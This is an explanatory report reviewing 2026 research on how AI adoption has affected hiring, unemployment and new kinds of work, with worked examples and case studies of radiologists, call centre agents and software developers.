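Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Denmark's statistical office has kept asking firms about AI since 2022, and a register records every wage payment in the country each month. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of the Danish central bank followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and firms in the same industries that reported no use.

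The adopters were larger from the start and employed more people in exposed occupations. To allow for this, Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it. Adopters fell further below their trends than non-adopters did, by 6 per cent after two years and 11 per cent by late 2025.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended about 15 per cent below trend. Whether such a firm shrank depends on its trend growth rate. A firm of 50 people growing by 10 per cent a year would have had about 67 after three years, and 15 per cent less is 57. At 4 per cent a year it would have had 56, and 15 per cent less is 48. Larger adopters stayed on trend overall but moved employment from exposed occupations to others.

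Among all adopters, employment in exposed occupations was about 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. The number of workers who had joined within the past two years was about 24 per cent below trend. Wages did not respond.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference. A firm may adopt AI because it already plans to employ fewer people, or because it cannot find recruits. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this is little evidence of a causal effect because the researchers fitted the trends to those years. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI was already doing the work of the people they did not hire. Some may have hired less because they expected that it soon would.

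Employment fell in Denmark's exposed industries, but AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the relationship between an industry's exposure and its job losses. The rest arises because those industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Some of those firms may have lost business to competitors that used AI, so a quarter could be too low. Even so, studies that compare exposed and unexposed workers without measuring adoption probably pick up a good deal that has nothing to do with AI.

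### Fewer hires without more layoffs

Danish adopters fell behind because they hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. The American payroll records show the same pattern. After 2022, hiring of young people fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell, by at least as much in exposed occupations, whereas mass dismissals would have raised it.

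A hypothetical employer with 1,000 junior staff, of whom 30 per cent leave or are promoted each year, has to hire 300 people a year to keep that number steady. If it hires 240 instead, it will have 940 juniors after one year, 898 after two and 869 after three. Its junior workforce will have shrunk by 13 per cent without any dismissals, so the decline would not appear in layoff figures.

Unemployment may not register it either. When the flows of people in and out of work are fairly steady, the unemployment rate settles near

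unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. If s is 1.2 per cent and f is 28 per cent, unemployment is 4.1 per cent. If hiring slows so that f falls by a tenth, unemployment rises to 4.5 per cent. But if s also falls by a tenth, because workers hold on to their jobs when others are scarce, the rate goes back to exactly 4.1 per cent. Newcomers then find it much harder to get in, and the headline figure is the same as before. Something like this has happened in the ADP sample, where hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure.

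The number of jobs involved is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points in the growth of those jobs therefore equals at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Unemployment would rise by that much only if everyone affected kept looking for work and found none. Many take other jobs, stay in education or stop searching, and official statistics do not count them as unemployed.

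*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also finds a slowdown in hiring. It finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas attribute the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer people going straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate, and not to layoffs or to unemployed people having trouble finding work. Kaymak asks a different question, why more people are unemployed, but agrees that layoffs are not the cause.

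In the Richmond Fed paper *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have seen a larger fall in their chances of finding work. In a companion Richmond Fed paper, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the national decline in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. Something besides AI has evidently made jobs harder to find, and it presumably affects exposed workers too.

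California may be an exception on layoffs. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows claims for unemployment insurance there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees as suggestive. California has many technology companies, so the effects of AI could appear there first, but so could the effects of other problems in the industry. Claims are also a poor measure of reduced hiring, because people who have never had a job generally cannot file them.

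### New graduates

Slower hiring should hurt graduates looking for a first job the most, but two studies published in September 2026 seem to disagree about them.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. This group's unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers and found no jump. The graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.

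They then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent. Earnings fell partly because graduates went into lower-paying sectors.

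Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop has lost a good deal of income but is not unemployed. One who goes back to university is not in Fairlie and Wu's sample. Their average also covers every subject, so results for subjects such as nursing and teaching could hide bad results for a few exposed majors. Comparing graduates with other young people can also hide an effect, because a graduate who takes a shop job may displace someone without a degree, which raises unemployment in the comparison group.

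Graduates' earnings fell, although the payroll records showed no clear relation between young people's starting pay and exposure to AI. Both findings can be true because payroll records compare the pay attached to jobs. If firms fill fewer well-paid junior posts at the same salary, pay in those posts doesn't change, but the people who would have filled them earn less elsewhere. A study of employers' payrolls will tend to miss that loss.

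### Why the results differ

The studies agree about more than their headlines suggest. Some report a large effect and others almost none partly because they count different people.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | People it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs in firms that use ADP | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | People hired by firms outside the sample |
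| Bonin and colleagues | Jobs in Danish firms | Early adopters and non-users, each against its own trend | Workers affected by other firms' use of AI |
| Kaymak | Unemployed people | More and less exposed occupations | People who have never had an occupation |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates' employment and earnings | Graduates by exposure | Older workers and people without degrees |
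| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployed graduates aged 22–25 | Earlier summers, older graduates, young people without degrees | Graduates in worse jobs or back in education |

#### Data source

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their ADP payroll records against the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed group fell behind employment in the least exposed group by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records. The gap in the survey was 2.2 points, and its margin of error was wide enough to include zero.

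The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 23.1 points in one and 21.3 in the other. In education, health and public administration, the payroll records show exposed jobs falling 7.4 points behind, while the survey shows them 24.5 points ahead. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024 to allow for more immigration, which may explain some of this difference. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

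The effect in office industries is fairly well established, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country, because schools, hospitals and public bodies may be taking on some of the young people whom banks and software firms no longer hire.

#### Age and the measure of exposure

Studies that pool workers of all ages find little sign that AI has displaced the most exposed. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, used several measures of exposure and found that unemployment had risen at most slightly more among exposed workers than among others. Exposed workers were also no more likely to leave the workforce or change occupation. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but some evidence that firms had slowed their hiring of younger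 people into exposed jobs. Anthropic sells AI, but its finding matches the other evidence.

The choice of exposure measure seems to matter less than age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, and in each case employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group fell by 10 to 13 per cent.

#### Education

EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) found that workers exposed to AI were better paid, more likely to have a degree and less likely to be unemployed than other workers. In a comparison of the two groups, a bad few years for graduates in general would therefore look like an effect of AI.

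When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a version that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 to 6, and the 6 could be due to chance. The lower figures are better if graduate occupations are doing badly for reasons other than AI, such as the schooling that students missed during the pandemic. But if AI is the reason, because it substitutes for what people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

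Problems specific to graduates should have little effect on occupations that employ few of them. Yet in these occupations, too, employment of young people fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. This suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

#### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, which has low exposure to AI, and allowing for this sensitivity only reduced the gap for young workers from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms. The gap kept widening after rates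 peaked, which is better evidence against interest rates as the cause.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Firms may be less willing to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person, and people can do many exposed jobs from home. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found an effect of exposure. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely.

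#### Trends that began before ChatGPT

During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, by about 13 points by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 relative employment was back at its 2018 and 2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the other 17 points need a different explanation, because the end of a boom should not push employment below its old level.

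Other evidence suggests that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. Nemecek, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, summarises research showing that the risk of unemployment in exposed jobs rose before ChatGPT and then levelled off in most US states. A study of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles found that the graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Research from the Cleveland Fed shows that young graduates' chances of finding a job have been declining since 2000. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar drops in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain that began in 2022, which is early for an effect of ChatGPT, released on 30 November that year.

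The employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19 per cent in the American states that use Claude most, and by less in the states that use it least. This suggests that AI is a cause, but the states that use Claude most are also likely to have more technology companies, which had several reasons to cut hiring. The difference by type of use is more persuasive, since neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously reduce hiring mainly in jobs where people hand tasks over to a model.

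AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs. The studies do not establish the size of the effect, but it is more likely to be well below 19 per cent than above it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. They also say their within-firm estimates became more sensitive to the method after they improved their data.

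### Why these studies cannot measure new tasks

An occupation's employment figures show the net change in jobs, but not how many were lost and how many were created. If the number of customer service agents on payrolls falls from 100 to 89, machines may have taken over the work of 11 agents, or the work of 30 while new tasks, such as checking the machines' replies, employed another 19. In either case, the fall is reasonable evidence that the occupation lost more work to displacement than it gained from new tasks.

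New occupations are also hard to identify in payroll records. ADP sorts its customers' job titles into the 2010 edition of the government's list of occupations, so a data scientist or prompt engineer is counted under an occupation that was already on that list. If that occupation is highly exposed to AI, the new jobs would offset some of its recorded losses without being identified as new work.

New work in the comparison group causes the opposite error, making displacement look larger than it is. Rainey notes that heavy investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. Most people who build equipment for data centres are in occupations with low exposure to AI, so the investment has added jobs to the comparison group. If 2 of the 10 points of growth in young people's less exposed jobs came from this boom, the shortfall for exposed workers would be 17.6 per cent without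 it instead of 19. The other 1.4 points would reflect new demand for other workers, not displacement.

Much new work also begins in new firms, which these data cover least well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they included firms that joined or left ADP, but few firms in their main sample have fewer than ten employees, and new specialties may first appear in firms that small. Americans have been applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate. Early research suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer but more senior people than other start-ups. If so, counting them would add some new work, but not much for the 22-year-olds whom larger employers have stopped hiring.

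## Jobs created or changed by AI since 2022

Payroll records cannot separate the jobs AI has created from those it has eliminated, so researchers have also asked workers what happened to them, compared job advertisements over time and looked at how particular occupations have changed.

### What workers report

In the most direct survey, reported in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, the sociologist Dixon (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Dixon asked whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, for example because AI had automated its tasks, and whether they had taken a job that "did not previously exist" before AI came into use, such as AI data labeller or AI compliance specialist. Dixon also asked about promotions they believed were related to AI, such as to their AI skills.

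| Since 2023, because of AI | Yes | No | Margin of error on "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 3% | 95% | ±1 |
| Took a job that did not exist before | 6% | 90% | ±1.3 |
| Gained a promotion or advancement | 9% | 88% | ±1.6 |

Dixon published no margins of error. The first margin comes from a blog post, SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), and the same formula, which assumes a random sample, gives the other two. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, so the true margins are probably wider.

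Subtracting the 3% share from the 6% share doesn't show whether AI has added jobs on balance, because the survey covered only people who had jobs. If 100 people lost their jobs to AI and 40 of them are still out of work, the survey can find only the other 60. It also leaves out graduates whom firms never hired, because they had no job to lose, although reduced hiring is the main way AI seems to have cut jobs.

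A new job does not necessarily add to total employment either. A clerk who leaves to become a data labeller answers yes to the second question, but employment rises only if the old employer refills the clerk's post. Someone who lost one job and found another could also answer yes to both questions.

Dixon acknowledges that workers find it hard to know whether AI cost them their job, and other surveys suggest that the results depend heavily on how the question is asked. SmarterArticles compares two of them. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. In a commercial survey of 1,000 laid-off workers in July, 53 per cent believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22 per cent said their employer had confirmed it. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports that, of 139 people who had lost jobs,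 3.9 per cent said in 2025 that AI had replaced their role and 9.3 per cent that it had reduced the need for it, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

Rare events are also easy to overcount. If 2 people in 100 misread Dixon's first question and wrongly answered yes, their answers would account for two-thirds of the reported losses.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 6,000 firms in four countries. More than 80 per cent of the executives said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity in the past three years, according to a news summary, longform.social's *Workers, bosses, disagree on whether AI will create jobs* (2026). The executives expected future job cuts, while workers expected more jobs.

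Fear of losing a job to AI is much more common than losing one. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. At the rate of job loss to AI that Dixon's respondents reported, the chance would be under 2 per cent, though that figure leaves out people who are still unemployed.

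### What employers advertise

Job advertisements show what employers want before new job titles reach the census index. LinkedIn found that postings for heads of AI, AI engineers and directors of AI had roughly doubled since 2023–24. But not every posting leads to a hire, and a company can retitle its technology director "head of AI" without adding a job.

The text of a job advertisement gives more information than its title. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) separates changes in which jobs employers post from changes in the tasks listed for comparable jobs. If a firm posts fewer advertisements for bookkeepers, the mix of jobs changes. If the remaining advertisements also drop "enter invoices" and add "review automated entries", the tasks have changed too, which a count of bookkeepers does not show. In January, MIT Media Lab's *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our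 Metrics Have Not Caught Up* (2026) argued that the work inside a job changes long before its title does, so job statistics inevitably record the change late.

Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary* found that demand was 16 per cent more likely to fall for the skills most exposed to automation than for other skills, and 7 per cent more likely to rise for those most exposed to augmentation. These differences are modest. If demand fell for 40 of every 100 other skills, it would have fallen for about 46 of every 100 most exposed to automation. Both changes were often greatest in the same jobs. A project manager, for example, may lose some tasks and become better at others without changing title.

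### The case for a jobs boom

In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created around a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023.

The Economist's figure of a million jobs appears to come from two calculations. Since 2023, employment in five industries that build and equip data centres, such as electrical contracting, has grown by about 320,000 more than trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Professional occupations close to AI, such as engineers, software developers and data scientists, have added about 730,000 more jobs than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as other professional occupations. The Economist accepts that some of these jobs would exist without AI, noting that grid upgrades and other factory building also employ electricians.

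Other estimates are similar in size but count different things. LinkedIn estimates that about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs were created between 2023 and 2025. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, used career histories to identify jobs that would not exist without AI, and estimates that they make up about 1 per cent of professional jobs, or around a million.

These counts cast doubt on the answers to Dixon's second question. Six per cent of the 163 million Americans in work is nearly 10 million people, about ten times The Economist's estimate. Many of those who said yes probably hold familiar jobs that now involve AI.

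The comparison between a million jobs gained and 200,000 lost is also uneven, because the gains include any growth above trend, while the losses include only layoffs attributed to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) warns that companies' accounts are unreliable. They can overstate or understate AI's effect. SIEPR suggests that some firms citing AI are really cutting jobs to free money to invest in it or to reverse pandemic over-hiring. But it also reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and unfilled posts.

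Employment in the shrinking occupations gives a better idea of the losses. The Economist reports that since January 2023 the number of customer service workers has fallen by about 10 per cent, and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by about 15 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply about 2.8 million customer service representatives, so the fall in customer service alone amounts to roughly 300,000 jobs. AI did not cause all of these losses or create all of the million jobs. The gains may still be larger than the losses, but by much less than five to one.

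Some of the new jobs are existing kinds of work for which there is now more demand, such as wiring data centres. Hourly pay among electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June, a sign of that demand. But the demand depends on companies continuing to build data centres, because a finished one needs technicians to maintain it but no longer needs the crew that built it.

Data labellers are closer to new work in the sense used for census titles. They sort and describe text, pictures and recordings so that models can learn from them. Dixon gave the job as an example of one AI had created, but Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, describes it as insecure and exploitative, and often done by marginalised workers around the world whom American employment figures don't cover. Labellers mostly do tasks that machines do badly, so that machines can learn to do them better. Each successful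 batch of labels reduces the need for more of the same kind, so labellers stay employed only while developers keep finding new things to teach the models.

Higher productivity may also be creating work in older professions. According to The Economist, the number of paralegals rose by 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025 and the number of market-research analysts by 6 per cent, while employment across all occupations rose by about 2.5 per cent. Levanon's analysis of federal data for 2025 shows that clerical and sales work declined sharply while much professional and managerial work grew faster. Many of those professions had exposure scores at least as high as those of clerks. Either the scores were wrong about which tasks machines would take over first, or there was more unmet demand for professionals' work than for clerks'.

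### Gains and losses in the same companies

Companies that use AI can reduce some kinds of work while expanding others. The economists Hampole and Papanikolaou explain this with a model of labour demand within the firm. The model uses two measures of an occupation's exposure to AI, the average exposure across its tasks and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them.

Suppose two clerks each have ten equally long tasks and an average exposure of 40 per cent. Software can do four of the first clerk's tasks completely and none of the other six, so that clerk can spend the freed hours on those six. Software can do 40 per cent of each of the second clerk's tasks, which leaves no untouched tasks to move to. The model predicts that demand will hold up better for the first clerk.

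Hampole and Papanikolaou used firms' historical recruiting links with universities to isolate differences in AI use that did not simply reflect how well the firms were doing. They found that AI strongly substituted for labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment, because firms that adopted it became more productive and needed more labour elsewhere.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched AI spending data from the payments company Ramp with workforce records for 21,559 American firms. Firms that spent the most increased employment by about 10 per cent after adopting AI, and entry-level employment by 12 per cent. Firms that spent little showed no significant change. Even customer service jobs grew by 6.3 per cent at firms that adopted AI, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF, *New Evidence Contradicts Myth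 That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026).

This is weaker evidence that AI complements workers than ITIF suggests, because a company that expects to grow has reasons both to hire and to buy more software. Many of the adopters were fast-growing companies backed by venture capital, as WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026) points out. In Denmark, by contrast, Bonin and colleagues found that small adopters fell below their earlier growth trends. Employment in customer service has fallen nationally, but it can still rise at a growing firm that takes customers from a shrinking one.

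### Radiologists

Radiologists remain in short supply even though software now does part of their work.

If the software cut the time per scan by a fifth, the same number of radiologists could read 25 per cent more scans, and a shortage would remain only if demand exceeded that larger capacity. An ageing population may account for the extra demand, so the shortage is poor evidence that automation created that demand.

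Radiologists still judge unclear findings and take responsibility for the report, and they now audit the software. In the model by Hampole and Papanikolaou, they resemble the first clerk, because they can spend the time that software saves on several demanding tasks.

### Call centre agents

Customer support jobs in the United States have fallen by only about 10 per cent since January 2023, according to The Economist's figures. HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said these jobs would be "totally, totally gone".

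In the Philippines, by contrast, call centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. About six of those nine years came before ChatGPT's release, though, so the total does not show how fast the industry has grown since. Emma Harrington, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks AI makes it easier to trade labour across borders by lowering language barriers. In an earlier study, automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, which supports the general idea.

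AI does not explain all of the American losses. A contributor to the online discussion *Where will call center workers go?* observes that outsourcing was already shrinking customer service jobs in the United States before 2022. The contributor argues that many outsourced agents merely read a company's website aloud to people who dislike using it, which language models do well. If so, overseas agents are more at risk than those in the United States who handle the difficult calls.

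A chatbot that IKEA introduced in 2021 took over routine customer questions, and by summer 2026 it dealt with nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA kept its 8,500 call centre workers and spent two years retraining them to handle harder cases and sell interior design by video (Trattner, 2026, *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*). Selling design is an old task, but it was new to these workers. IKEA could offer it because it already sold furniture, whereas a contractor that only answers calls for other companies has no such product.

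Some software helps customer-service agents instead of answering for them. In a 2023 study of more than 5,000 agents, an AI assistant raised hourly productivity by 14 per cent, according to Fortune. At that rate, agents can handle the same number of calls in about 12 per cent fewer hours, so employment holds steady only if customers make 14 per cent more calls or companies give these agents more work.

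### Software developers

AI can write large parts of a program from a description, and many developers now spend their time directing it and reviewing its code. A manager of software teams told Trattner that engineers generate the code, verify it and test it, and that some now find the job boring.

Industry analyst Bersin argues in *Why AI Is A Massive Job-Creation Technology, Despite What You Think* that writing code was never the core of software developers' work. Developers also find out how a business operates, design the structure of a system and set up ways to test it. Employment has been consistent with this view so far. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting in February, put software employment at a record high. But total employment can rise while the mix of workers changes, and payroll records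 show young people losing ground in the most exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Tasks that machines have taken over, wholly or partly | Tasks that people still do | New or growing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Flagging urgent scans, measuring organs, drafting reports | Judging unclear findings, using the patient's history, signing reports | Auditing software, deciding which scans it may read alone |
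| Call centre agents | Answering routine questions | Settling disputes, making exceptions to the rules | Taking cases the chatbot could not resolve, selling by video |
| Software developers | Writing code, running routine tests | Finding out what users need, designing systems | Instructing AI agents, reviewing their code |

### Checking as new work

All three occupations now involve more checking of machine output. In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, wrongly reported in an AI-written summary that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had only posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misread a word. At the newspapers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

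Much of this work has no job title of its own. Trattner cites a poll of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57 per cent of managers said they had fixed or redone work in which a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. None of them would count as doing new work in the census index, so counts of job titles can miss new tasks as well as exaggerate how secure they are.

Checking a machine's work usually takes less time than producing the work by hand, so in fields such as programming, where people used to do the work, checking makes up for only part of the loss unless demand grows a great deal. If writing a summary takes 15 minutes and checking one takes 3, an editor can check as many summaries as five people used to write, and employment holds steady only if the newspaper publishes five times as many. Checking is a net addition where the machine makes something that nobody made before.

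How long employers keep people checking machines' work depends on how reliable the machines become and what their mistakes cost. If a check takes $2 of an employee's time and a mistake costs $500, checking every item is worthwhile as long as the machine errs more than once in 250 items. If it errs once in 1,000, the employer saves money by checking only a sample. If a mistake costs $50,000, as a mistake in reading a scan might, even a $20 check is worthwhile until the error rate falls below one in 2,500.

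These figures assume that checkers notice every mistake. Trattner doubts this, because an editor who finds nothing wrong for a month stops reading closely. In 2013 American regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because reliable automation had weakened their skills. If checkers catch only half the mistakes, a check is worth half as much, and the employer in the first example should stop checking everything once errors fall below one in 125.

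Machines can also do some of the checking, though the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index was far more lenient than the human judges. Checking text or code relies mainly on knowledge retrieval, where machines are strongest, and checking designs and pictures relies on perception, where they are improving fast. People's advantage at spotting errors will therefore probably shrink soonest in office work, though someone still has to check the machines' checks.

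### Exceptions and directions

In practice, an exception is whatever the machine can't do yet, so handling exceptions is less safe from automation than its need for adaptivity suggests. When IKEA's chatbot resolves 75 per cent of its conversations, people handle the other 25 per cent. If the chatbot improved to 87.5 per cent, their work would halve. The same 12.5-point gain from 25 per cent would have removed only a sixth of it. Steady gains in the share a machine resolves can therefore remove a growing proportion of the remaining human work.

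Earlier machines followed fixed rules, so they could hardly help with cases the rules didn't cover. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) sets out the argument that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation because it isn't bound by such rules. That is a good reason to expect AI to assist workers at first. But a system flexible enough to help a customer service agent with an unusual complaint may also learn to settle it alone. The agent's remaining advantages would then be the authority to grant a refund, which a company can also give to software, and the customer's wish to talk to a person.

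Directing AI requires knowing what people want. A developer may learn only in a meeting that the accounts department ignores half of the official procedure. Language models are better at writing code than at discovering such facts, because they can look up what people have written down but have to be told the rest. This is partly a problem of access, which an employer can reduce by recording meetings and connecting models to its messages. Skill at phrasing instructions for models is less secure than knowledge of what people want, since it matters less as models get better at handling vague requests.

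Radiologists are the best protected of the three groups because their errors have serious consequences and the law requires someone to take responsibility for the report, although software is already good at much of their perceptual work. Agents who handle overflow from a chatbot are the least protected, and developers fall between them. Being a bottleneck may raise pay in any of these occupations for a time, but EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible.
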